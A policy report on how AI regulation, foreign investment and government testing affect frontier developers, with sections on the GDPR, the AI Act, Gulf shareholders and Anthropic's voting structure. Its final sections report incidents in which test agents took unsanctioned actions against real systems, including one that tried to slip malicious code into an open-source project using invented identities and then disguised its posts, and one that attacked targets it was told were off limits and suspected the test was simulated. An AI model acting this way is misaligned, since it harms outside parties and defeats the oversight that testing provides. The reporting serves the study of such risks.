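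This timing doesn't fit the GDPR explanation well. In the model that Janßen and colleagues use, the owner of an unprofitable app keeps it running until the law takes effect and then withdraws it. Some owners surely acted a few weeks early, but more than 100,000 of them are unlikely to have done so on the same day. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, offers another check. Its number of apps fell by 8 percent before the law took effect and by about a tenth in the quarters afterward.

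The GDPR still had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019 and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had quit by then, so the true shares may be higher, but it suggests a loss of less than a third of the store's apps.

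These apps didn't move to another country. The law applies based on where users are, so an app developer in Berlin would have gained nothing by moving to Boston while keeping its European customers. The study is therefore evidence about companies withdrawing products.

### Why a start-up is a poor guide to a frontier developer

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a rule costs US$2 million a year in lawyers, staff and testing. That equals 40 percent of the total funding of a start-up that has raised US$5 million, but less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's 2025 operating costs of about US$12.65 billion.

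An investor can also replace a start-up more easily than a frontier lab. A fund that avoids a data company in Paris can find a similar one in Boston, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a fund that wants shares in one has to accept the rules it operates under. American investors have less reason to see Anthropic or OpenAI as unfamiliar foreign companies. Distance from the venture was part of the problem in the GDPR studies, where the average distance between lead investors and EU ventures shrank by 14 percent.

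The start-up studies may be too reassuring about rules that delay a product's release. The GDPR raised costs and reduced what companies could earn from personal data, but it didn't make them wait for permission to release a finished product. No natural experiment has shown how investors would respond to a rule that delayed a frontier model for months.

### Investment since the AI Act

Hennings and Schiereck (2026), in *Limited capital?*, compared venture investment in AI companies in Europe and the United States from 2000 to 2025. They concluded that Europe's problem is poor financing of AI start-ups rather than a shortage of them. They did not try to isolate the effect of any law, but the second period in their analysis happens to begin in the quarter when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the third in the quarter when the Act entered into force.

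| Quarterly average | 2000 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deals, Europe | 242 | 1,307 | 1,021 |
| AI deals, United States | 341 | 1,847 | 1,818 |
| AI investment, Europe | US$0.4 billion | US$4.1 billion | US$4.4 billion |
| AI investment, United States | US$1.9 billion | US$18.3 billion | US$42.2 billion |

The proposal alone doesn't seem to have driven investors away. American AI investment was 5.3 times Europe's before 2021 and 4.5 times in the three years after the proposal. The ratio then rose to 9.5, mainly because American investment more than doubled. Europe's still grew by 9 percent.

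The deal counts are less favorable to the case for the Act. Hennings and Schiereck say Europe kept pace with the United States, which is true relative to the years before 2021. From the second period to the third, however, European deals fell by 22 percent and American deals by 2 percent. A deterrent effect on small companies could explain this difference, but so could a general shortage of European venture capital.

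Another reason for caution is that "Europe" here includes the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU and accounted for about 31 percent of European venture investment in 2021–2024. The paper's abstract also mentions about 8,000 funding rounds, but its tables include more than 107,000 deals. In addition, a few very large deals can greatly change any total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that such deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also found that IT infrastructure's share of European AI venture capital in 2025 drops from 65 to 28 percent if one counts only the rows for EU members.

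Hennings and Schiereck blame problems that predate the AI Act: few large European funds, cautious pension funds and stock markets that make it hard for investors to sell their shares. They think the Act could add to these by burdening small companies. They also cite Weik and colleagues, who found that start-ups with foreign investors, especially American ones, are more likely to relocate, usually to the United States. Companies that move may therefore be following capital more than escaping rules, although rules that discourage investors could also indirectly lead companies to move.

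Studies of particular industries and companies offer little evidence of a general flight. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI medical devices over six years and found no lasting, statistically significant change in approvals or patent filings after the Act's announcement, though one set of OECD data showed a difference between EU and non-EU countries. Medical devices already faced strict rules, so the Act may have mattered less there than it would for a chatbot company.

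Investors even expected some companies to benefit. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study, examined share prices around the April 2021 proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns, and the effect was stronger for those with earlier compliance experience. A new rule may do less harm to a company that already has the lawyers and procedures to comply than to its competitors. But a rise in relative share prices doesn't mean the industry as a whole gained.

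### Rules aimed at the money itself

Governments sometimes turn capital away on purpose, for example through investment screening. Britain's screening law, in force since January 2022, lists AI among seventeen sensitive sectors in which investors must notify the government before they buy a large enough stake. The first review can take 30 working days. A start-up that must pay salaries next month may prefer a domestic investor who needs no approval, even if the foreign one is harmless.

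The size of this effect is hard to measure because a deal that nobody proposes leaves no record. Governments also tend to screen sectors where foreign interest is growing, which can hide a decline in investment caused by the screening. A frontier developer can wait six weeks for a large investment without much harm, so here too the burden probably falls mostly on small companies.

Governments also restrict outbound investment. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and required them to report investments in developers of some smaller systems. American venture investment in China had already been falling for years, so it is uncertain how much the rule has reduced it.

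The history of Manus, a start-up founded in China that builds AI agents, suggests how such rules might affect where companies locate. In April 2025 Manus raised US$75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, and the Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark about the deal. Within a few months Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in Beijing, and in December Meta agreed to buy it. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it was far easier to move than a developer with its own data centres. It may also have moved to gain foreign customers and better access to American technology. Still, this is a clearer case of an AI company changing countries than anything the AI Act has produced among frontier developers, and the rules involved concerned investment and national security.

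### Products that reached Europe late

Large companies have repeatedly released AI products late in the EU, or kept them out.

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Postponed in June 2023, released in July | Ireland's data protection regulator said it lacked information about privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Held back in June 2024, released in a limited form in March 2025 | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts |
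| Apple Intelligence | Held back in June 2024, reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Apple said that EU competition law might force it to weaken privacy and security |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from July 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |

The reasons concern data protection, competition law and uncertainty. None of the companies blamed a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and all four decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The decisions show that developers will treat Europe separately when they object strongly enough to a rule, which weakens the hope that they will always apply European standards worldwide.

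Companies also have a motive to exaggerate, because withholding a product puts pressure on politicians. Meta planned to offer its multimodal models in Britain, where data protection law was still almost the same as the GDPR, so the wording of the law can't have been the whole problem. Meta may have expected British regulators to be quicker or more lenient, or it may have wanted to put pressure on EU politicians.

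A delay can also be a sign that a regulator has influence. Before Bard reached the EU, Google gave users more information and changed their privacy controls, according to the Irish regulator. The delay lasted about a month. These changes concerned privacy, not safety, but a safety regulator could use a short delay in the same way.

Smaller developers also change their products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly because of data handling and safety checks. Sixty percent had made no such changes. The percentages don't show whether the removed features were useful or unsafe.

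### Threats to leave

The best-known figure on relocation comes from a survey that the German organisation appliedAI published with other European AI groups in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes the sample as more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. The AI Man, a newsletter, reports that 16 percent of the start-ups, fewer than twenty companies, were considering either stopping AI development or relocating. The figure combines these two very different plans. Nine of the 15 investors said they were shifting towards lower-risk AI.

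At least a third of the start-ups expected their products to count as high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent, so some may have considered leaving because of duties that would never apply to them. The organisers also represented companies with an interest in lighter rules. In mid-2025, according to Vestbee, more than thirty founders and investors signed an open letter warning that the Act would discourage investment and cause Europe to fall behind. The letter is good evidence of what the signatories wanted from Brussels, but not of what they did afterwards.

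Frontier developers have made similar threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened several European offices and signed the Code of Practice. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the Act's new duties began. A company preparing to leave the EU wouldn't open such offices, but they mostly sell to and support customers, so they are little evidence of where a company will train its next model.

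In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. There is no public sign that SB 53, or New York's later law on frontier models, has made a frontier developer move. SpaceX, which now owns SpaceXAI, announced a move from California to Texas in July 2024, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed a state law on schools and gender identity. He publicly supported SB 1047 a month later.

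The absence of departures is weak evidence of how developers would respond to heavier regulation. New York's law covers frontier models that people use in the state, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas. The law's main duties also don't begin until January 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state, as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring. Developers may also have stayed because current rules are light or because of the difficulty of moving described earlier.

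### Researchers

The number of researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. If strict rules were pushing European researchers there, arrivals should have held up or risen as the AI Act took shape. This evidence isn't decisive, because visa policy could have reduced arrivals even if more researchers wanted to leave Europe.

Hiring data don't suggest an exodus either. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* tracks an index of AI hiring across 27 countries. The median was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025, as the AI Act began to apply. Part of that rise was a recovery to earlier levels. Hiring also tended to be higher in the year after a country attracted more venture capital, but the link disappears under some statistical methods. If the link is real, regulation could still affect researchers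 indirectly by reducing the number of start-ups that can afford to hire them.

### What a government should expect

Of the four movements, the shift in investment has the strongest evidence, and it most affects young, data-dependent companies with foreign backers. Delayed product launches are also well documented, mainly for large technology companies, and most delays last less than a year. There is very little evidence that safety rules have led a frontier developer to move its headquarters or research, or researchers to emigrate.

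A government that regulates AI is therefore more likely to lose some of its future companies than its power over today's frontier developers. It can reduce that risk by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties. The AI Act partly does this, because few start-ups can afford enough compute to reach its threshold for systemic risk.

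## Do foreign investors and host countries gain a say over safety?

A developer that stays in its home country can still sell shares to a foreign government. Funds backed by Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in American frontier developers, and an Abu Dhabi company is building a data centre that OpenAI will use. If these shareholders and hosts can affect how a developer tests or releases its models, the home country has to share its influence with them.

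### What a stake buys

An investor with enough votes can elect directors, who can hold back a release or dismiss the chief executive. An investor with few votes can still negotiate a seat on the board, or a place as an observer, who hears the discussion but can't vote. It can also ask for information rights, such as regular accounts or briefings on coming models. It has less formal influence too, because a company that hopes for more of its money has reason to keep it happy. A host country's power is physical and doesn't depend on owning shares.

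Reports of a large investment can make a small stake look big, because a funding round usually covers only a small part of the company. An investor's stake is

s = I / V

where I is the investment and V is the company's value after the round. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put US$3 billion into a US$20 billion round at xAI, the developer now called SpaceXAI, according to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) gives xAI's value a few months earlier as US$200 billion. If that was still its value before the new money arrived, the stake works out as follows.

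1. HUMAIN supplied 3/20, or 15 percent, of the round.
2. The round made up 20/220, or about 9 percent, of the company.
3. HUMAIN therefore owned 3/220, or about 1.4 percent, of xAI.

HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. If investors valued xAI more highly by then, the stake was even smaller. SpaceX then merged with xAI, and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. If we assume xAI made up a fifth of the merged company, HUMAIN's share fell to about 0.3 percent.

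The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, co-led its February 2026 funding round. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the round raised US$30 billion at a valuation of US$380 billion. All the investors in the round together therefore bought about 8 percent of the company.

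MGX has not published the size of its stake in Anthropic, but its profit gives a rough idea. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts its unrealised gain at about US$20 billion. That is 1.3 percent of Anthropic's US$1.5 trillion valuation at listing, which includes employees' share options, or 1 percent of the US$2 trillion it briefly reached on its first day of trading. The stake must be worth somewhat more than the gain, since it also includes the money MGX invested.

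### The Gulf shareholders

| Investor | State behind it | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI |

MGX has the widest holdings. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, chairs both MGX and G42, which is building the data centre for OpenAI. He therefore oversees a shareholder in three American developers and the landlord of one of them, which gives him a stronger position than MGX's small stakes suggest.

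MGX invests outside money as well as Abu Dhabi's. It has raised around US$50 billion from sovereign funds in the region and from global investors, according to Semafor. Those investors presumably want a return, which limits how far MGX could sacrifice profit for a political aim.

MGX owns shares in three rival developers, which gives it some reason to prefer caution. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cut more corners the more they dislike losing to a rival. A fund that owns part of every team loses less whichever one wins, so MGX has little to gain by urging OpenAI to skip a test to beat Anthropic to a release. But each developer also has reason to tell MGX little, in case the information helps a competitor.

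### Why Anthropic took Gulf money

Anthropic at first declined Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report that The American Bazaar cites. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

A developer that turns away an investor can't always stop it from buying shares from somebody else. Gulf investors bought into Anthropic this way in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its shares in the company. A company owned by Mubadala bought about US$500 million of them. The Dubai property group DAMAC paid another US$50 million, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

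In July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. In the message, published in WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, he estimated that the Middle East had US$100 billion or more to invest. He thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money, and he accepted that taking it would probably enrich dictators.

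Amodei distinguished between accepting Gulf investment and building data centres in the Gulf. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters there because authoritarian governments could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He proposed taking a "purely financial investment" that would give the investors no such control. He wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for a ban on big data centres in the Gulf and lost, and that its competitors were now gaining an advantage from Gulf deals. He did not think it hypocritical to support banning something for everyone and then do it after the ban had failed.

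He also warned that investors who might join later rounds would have some "soft power", and that the largest sums might be hard to get without making other commitments. He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without such commitments and "hold firm if they ask".

Amodei's message is unusually good evidence because he was writing to his own employees, not to the public or investors. It shows that the need for capital changed Anthropic's policy on who could fund it. The policy change was not itself a safety outcome, but Amodei, a chief executive who wanted the money, expected that accepting it would make some later demands harder to refuse.

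The Qatar Investment Authority joined a US$13 billion round two months later, and MGX invested in 2026. If Anthropic started training its models in the Gulf after taking the region's money, that would test Amodei's resolve more clearly.

### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its voting rules public. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

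| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9 percent in total |
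| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The co-founders can decide who fills the other three seats with their single share, so MGX couldn't elect a director against their wishes even if every other Class A shareholder voted with it.

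Voting power at Anthropic has little to do with financial stake. Each co-founder owns about 1.4 percent of the company, according to Rahman (2026) in *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions*, so MGX may have about as much money at stake as Amodei does. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company but cast just over half the votes. They decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can control the whole bloc, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

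The founders' control may not last. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. Ordinary shareholders could then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors would need several annual elections to replace them all. A patient sovereign fund could gain some influence this way, but the trust would still appoint the majority of directors.

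These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from foreign and American shareholders equally. They make the company safer only if the trustees and founders use their freedom to put safety first. The board has a safety and risk committee, but a shareholder who thought Anthropic was becoming careless would have no more power to correct it than one who wanted faster releases.

The other two developers with Gulf shareholders, OpenAI and SpaceX, are governed differently. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any say HUMAIN has over safety there depends on whether Musk is willing to listen.

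### How the United States reviews foreign stakes

American law also discourages foreign investors from acquiring the rights they would need to influence a developer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can require changes to a deal, and the president can block one.

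CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. The law has no fixed percentage for control, which means the power to decide important matters, so a small stake with special rights could count. For businesses that handle critical technology or sensitive personal data, which very probably include frontier developers, the committee can also review a smaller investment if it brings any of these:

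- access to technical information that isn't public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

A fund that buys 1 percent and gets none of these rights is a passive investor and normally needs no approval. If a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of a fund, the fund generally must notify CFIUS before it acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in such a business. None of the Gulf stakes is likely to be close to 25 percent. President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 welcomed passive investment from all foreign investors.

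CFIUS does sometimes act against much smaller targets. In 2023 the US government reportedly made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American chip designer.

The CFIUS review protects American security, which is a narrower aim than making AI safe. A fund that asked for an observer's seat to monitor testing would face the same scrutiny as one seeking to copy the technology. Passive investors face no such review, but they can still use the soft power that Amodei described, because CFIUS can't easily regulate a developer's hope of further investment.

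### What a stock-market listing changes

A stock market listing makes that hope less important. As with public money, a developer will accept a fund's conditions only if they cost it no more than the part of the offer it couldn't raise elsewhere. Suppose a fund offers US$5 billion. If the developer could raise only 60 percent of that elsewhere, it would accept conditions costing up to US$2 billion. If it could raise 98 percent by selling shares to the public, the limit would drop to US$100 million.

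Anthropic had US$131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, and received about US$79.4 billion more from the listing. Before counting any revenue, that was about three times the US$69.8 billion it owed within a year under its compute and other commitments. But those commitments total about US$895 billion over the longer term, so Anthropic might need large investors again if revenue fell short.

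US securities rules also restrict listed companies from giving selected investors important information before everyone else, so private briefings usually become rarer once a company lists. A shareholder with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares must disclose its stake, but a fund that owns 1 percent is well below that threshold.

Large shareholders can't quickly punish Anthropic by selling, either. Those with more than 0.5 percent, probably including MGX, agreed to keep their shares for up to 365 days, with some exceptions. After that, MGX can sell freely, and a large sale could briefly push the price down. This is a weak threat against a company worth more than US$1 trillion, because many others would buy the shares.

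Some foreign shareholders have influence that does not come from their shares. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, bought shares in a US$26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Its role as a manufacturer gives it far more influence than any votes those shares might carry, because Anthropic could replace TSMC's money within days but not its factories.

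OpenAI still depends on private investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies in November 2026, while funds in the region reportedly discussed joining a round of US$20 billion to US$30 billion. Even if Gulf funds supplied the full US$30 billion, they would get only about 3.4 percent of OpenAI at its US$852 billion valuation from earlier in the year, and less at a higher valuation. But Abu Dhabi would also be a customer and a host, so OpenAI would have more to lose by refusing a request than if Abu Dhabi were only an investor.

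### Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, in Abu Dhabi on a campus that could grow to five gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. The first 200 megawatts were nearly finished by October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*.

Hancock puts the cost of the entire campus at around US$30 billion. That figure fits the one-gigawatt cluster much better, because by Epoch AI's estimate five gigawatts would cost about US$190 billion, including chips.

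Electricity is the UAE's strongest source of influence. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Only the state can plan for that load, and officials could slow the next phase by delaying its supply. They could also withhold building permits or engineers' visas, or shut the site down.

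Cutting the power would stop the computers without changing the model, which OpenAI could run elsewhere. OpenAI has put its total computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts, so the 200-megawatt first phase is roughly a tenth of that and a smaller share of what it has now. Losing the first phase would hurt customers if OpenAI had no spare capacity, but it wouldn't force OpenAI to change how it tests models. The full gigawatt would give Abu Dhabi more leverage, particularly if OpenAI used it for a training run it couldn't easily move.

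A host country that used this power would lose rent and the trust of other foreign companies, and the US government could stop chip exports to it. A threat to use the power is therefore more believable in a serious political dispute than in an argument over one safety test.

The US government has already attached conditions to those chips. In a May 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE promised to tighten its protections against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not detail those requirements in its announcement. Shipments to the UAE also fall under the licensing rule of November 2026.

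These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips away from China, but stricter security at a data centre can also protect the models that run there. The United States may therefore have more say over safety in this building than the UAE does. The UAE could pass its own law on testing models that run on its soil, but a developer that disliked the law could serve its customers from elsewhere.

Theft of a model's weights is a greater danger than a power cut. Physical access to a server makes the weights easier to copy, and a government can pressure local staff. Encryption and strict access controls make theft harder, but few companies can be confident of keeping out a determined state. OpenAI would have no more control over a stolen copy than over an open-weight model that someone had downloaded.

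Data centres are also exposed to attack by the host country's enemies. Soon after war broke out in the Gulf, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Zanon describes a reported redesign that would split the Abu Dhabi project into smaller sites. Spreading the computers out would make a single attack less damaging, but operators would have more buildings to guard against thieves.

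### Has an investor or host changed a safety decision?

Neither Amodei's memo nor the reporting on Gulf stakes by Hancock, Semafor and WIRED describes a case in which a foreign investor or host country made a developer test a model differently, delay it or release it sooner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day Anthropic listed that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Such a promise is easy to make and can't show what happens in private.

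The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against foreign influence if such influence would probably become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign investor has influenced a safety decision. If such influence would become public only one time in five, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 26 percent. If it would become public nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. The first case fits a fund manager's phone call about a release date, which would rarely become public, and the second fits a power cut at a large data centre, which would be hard to hide.

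For Stargate UAE, the lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first phase was still unfinished in October 2026, so Abu Dhabi did not yet have a working cluster to switch off. Anthropic's voting rules are firmer evidence. US law requires a prospectus to describe the rights attached to a company's shares, and none of Anthropic's five share classes gives a foreign fund a veto.

Investors can have influence beyond their formal rights, as OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had committed about US$13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing, but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days. Microsoft is American, and the dispute was about who should lead the company rather than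 about a particular model. But an investor without a vote had helped to reverse the board's decision, mainly because it could offer the staff jobs and computing power, which no Gulf fund could have done in 2023.

Foreign investment has also improved security in at least one case, but the investor was American. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest US$1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The American and Emirati governments backed the deal with security assurances, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 needed American chips and cloud technology, which Microsoft and the US government could withhold. The Gulf funds have no comparable leverage over a developer that can sell shares to the public.

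## Have public testing and oversight laws changed what developers do?

There is almost no public evidence that foreign investors have influenced how developers test or release their models. Government influence should be easier to judge, because governments that test models or regulate developers publish many of their findings, and developers publicly describe their safeguards. But a safeguard that appears after a government test isn't necessarily a result of that test. In 2026 developers were also dealing with models that had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave them a reason to change their practices even if no government had asked.

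### When a state deserves the credit

A state can fairly claim a safety outcome if the evidence meets four conditions:

- there is a record of a change in a model, its safeguards, its testing or its release
- the change came after the state acted, and soon enough for a connection to be plausible
- the developer probably wouldn't have made the change anyway, or would have made it much later
- the change made serious harm less likely.

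What the developer would have done anyway is the hardest to judge. Let p₁ be the chance that a developer makes a change when the state acts, and p₀ the chance that it makes the same change when the state does nothing. If the change happens, the chance that the state made the difference is

A = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how many illnesses an exposure caused. It assumes that state action never discourages a change.

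In a hypothetical case, a government tester reports a flaw, and the developer then has a 95 percent chance of fixing it within a month. An alert developer might have had a 76 percent chance without the report, so the government gets 20 percent of the credit for the fix. A careless developer might have had a 19 percent chance, so the government gets 80 percent. If the fix lowers the chance of a serious attack that year by one percentage point, the report lowers it by 0.19 points with the alert developer and 0.76 points with the careless one.

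Nobody can observe p₀, but clues include the developer's stated reasons, whether it announced the change beforehand, and whether companies that the state never contacted did the same. For instance, the June 2026 export order led to a new classifier within weeks, but Anthropic would probably have fixed the flaw anyway.

### A tester without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department and has no legal power over developers, so it can't demand a model, order a fix or delay a release. It receives models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

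Developers let AISI's testers switch off some of the filters that protect the public version of a model, so that the testers can learn what it could do for a capable attacker. The testers check how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, whether it can help with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They also increasingly test whether a model stays within its instructions and whether people can monitor its reasoning.

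Because access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes AISI's report on one model can withhold the next, which gives AISI a reason to soften its criticism. AISI's record in 2026 is some evidence against this worry. Within two months it published embarrassing findings about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra in between.

### The runs of July 2026

AISI tests AI agents' cyber skills on what it calls ranges, simulated networks that the agents have to break into. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was using seven models to compare an old range with a new one in late July. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

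On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They then found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
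| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

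Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent, but these figures are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, so agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve them within the rules, but some agents went beyond the intended scope even when they had everything they needed.

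The clearest changes after this episode were at AISI itself, which set out to restrict internet access on its ranges, monitor runs as they happen and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These steps should lower risk, but part of the risk came from AISI's own tests, because it had accepted open internet access for weaker models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

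OpenAI replied on 4 August by promising to review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to agree on scope, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate and monitor a test, and when to stop it. The promise alone doesn't change how OpenAI works with testers, and the review could make outside tests less informative if OpenAI became too reluctant to lower its safeguards for them.

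### Testing GPT-6 Astra before its release

AISI based a new test on the July incident and similar cases at the developers. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not attack real systems. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI published its account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI released Astra.

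The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model on 3 September, had already described the tests. It gives a lower figure of 60 runs in 499, or 12 percent, probably because the runs were different or were counted differently. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply. It sometimes went ahead anyway, even when it had recognised the reply as automated. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the environment to be simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. But in earlier incidents, other models had called their surroundings fake and then attacked real systems.

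Astra looked safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with "honeypots", forbidden targets that testers plant to see whether a model will attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. Astra may be better at respecting stated limits than at inferring unstated ones. The test also drew on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had spent weeks trying not to repeat, so Astra may have been unusually well prepared for it.

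This disagreement is a good reason to have an independent tester. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra was less likely than earlier models to attack outsiders.

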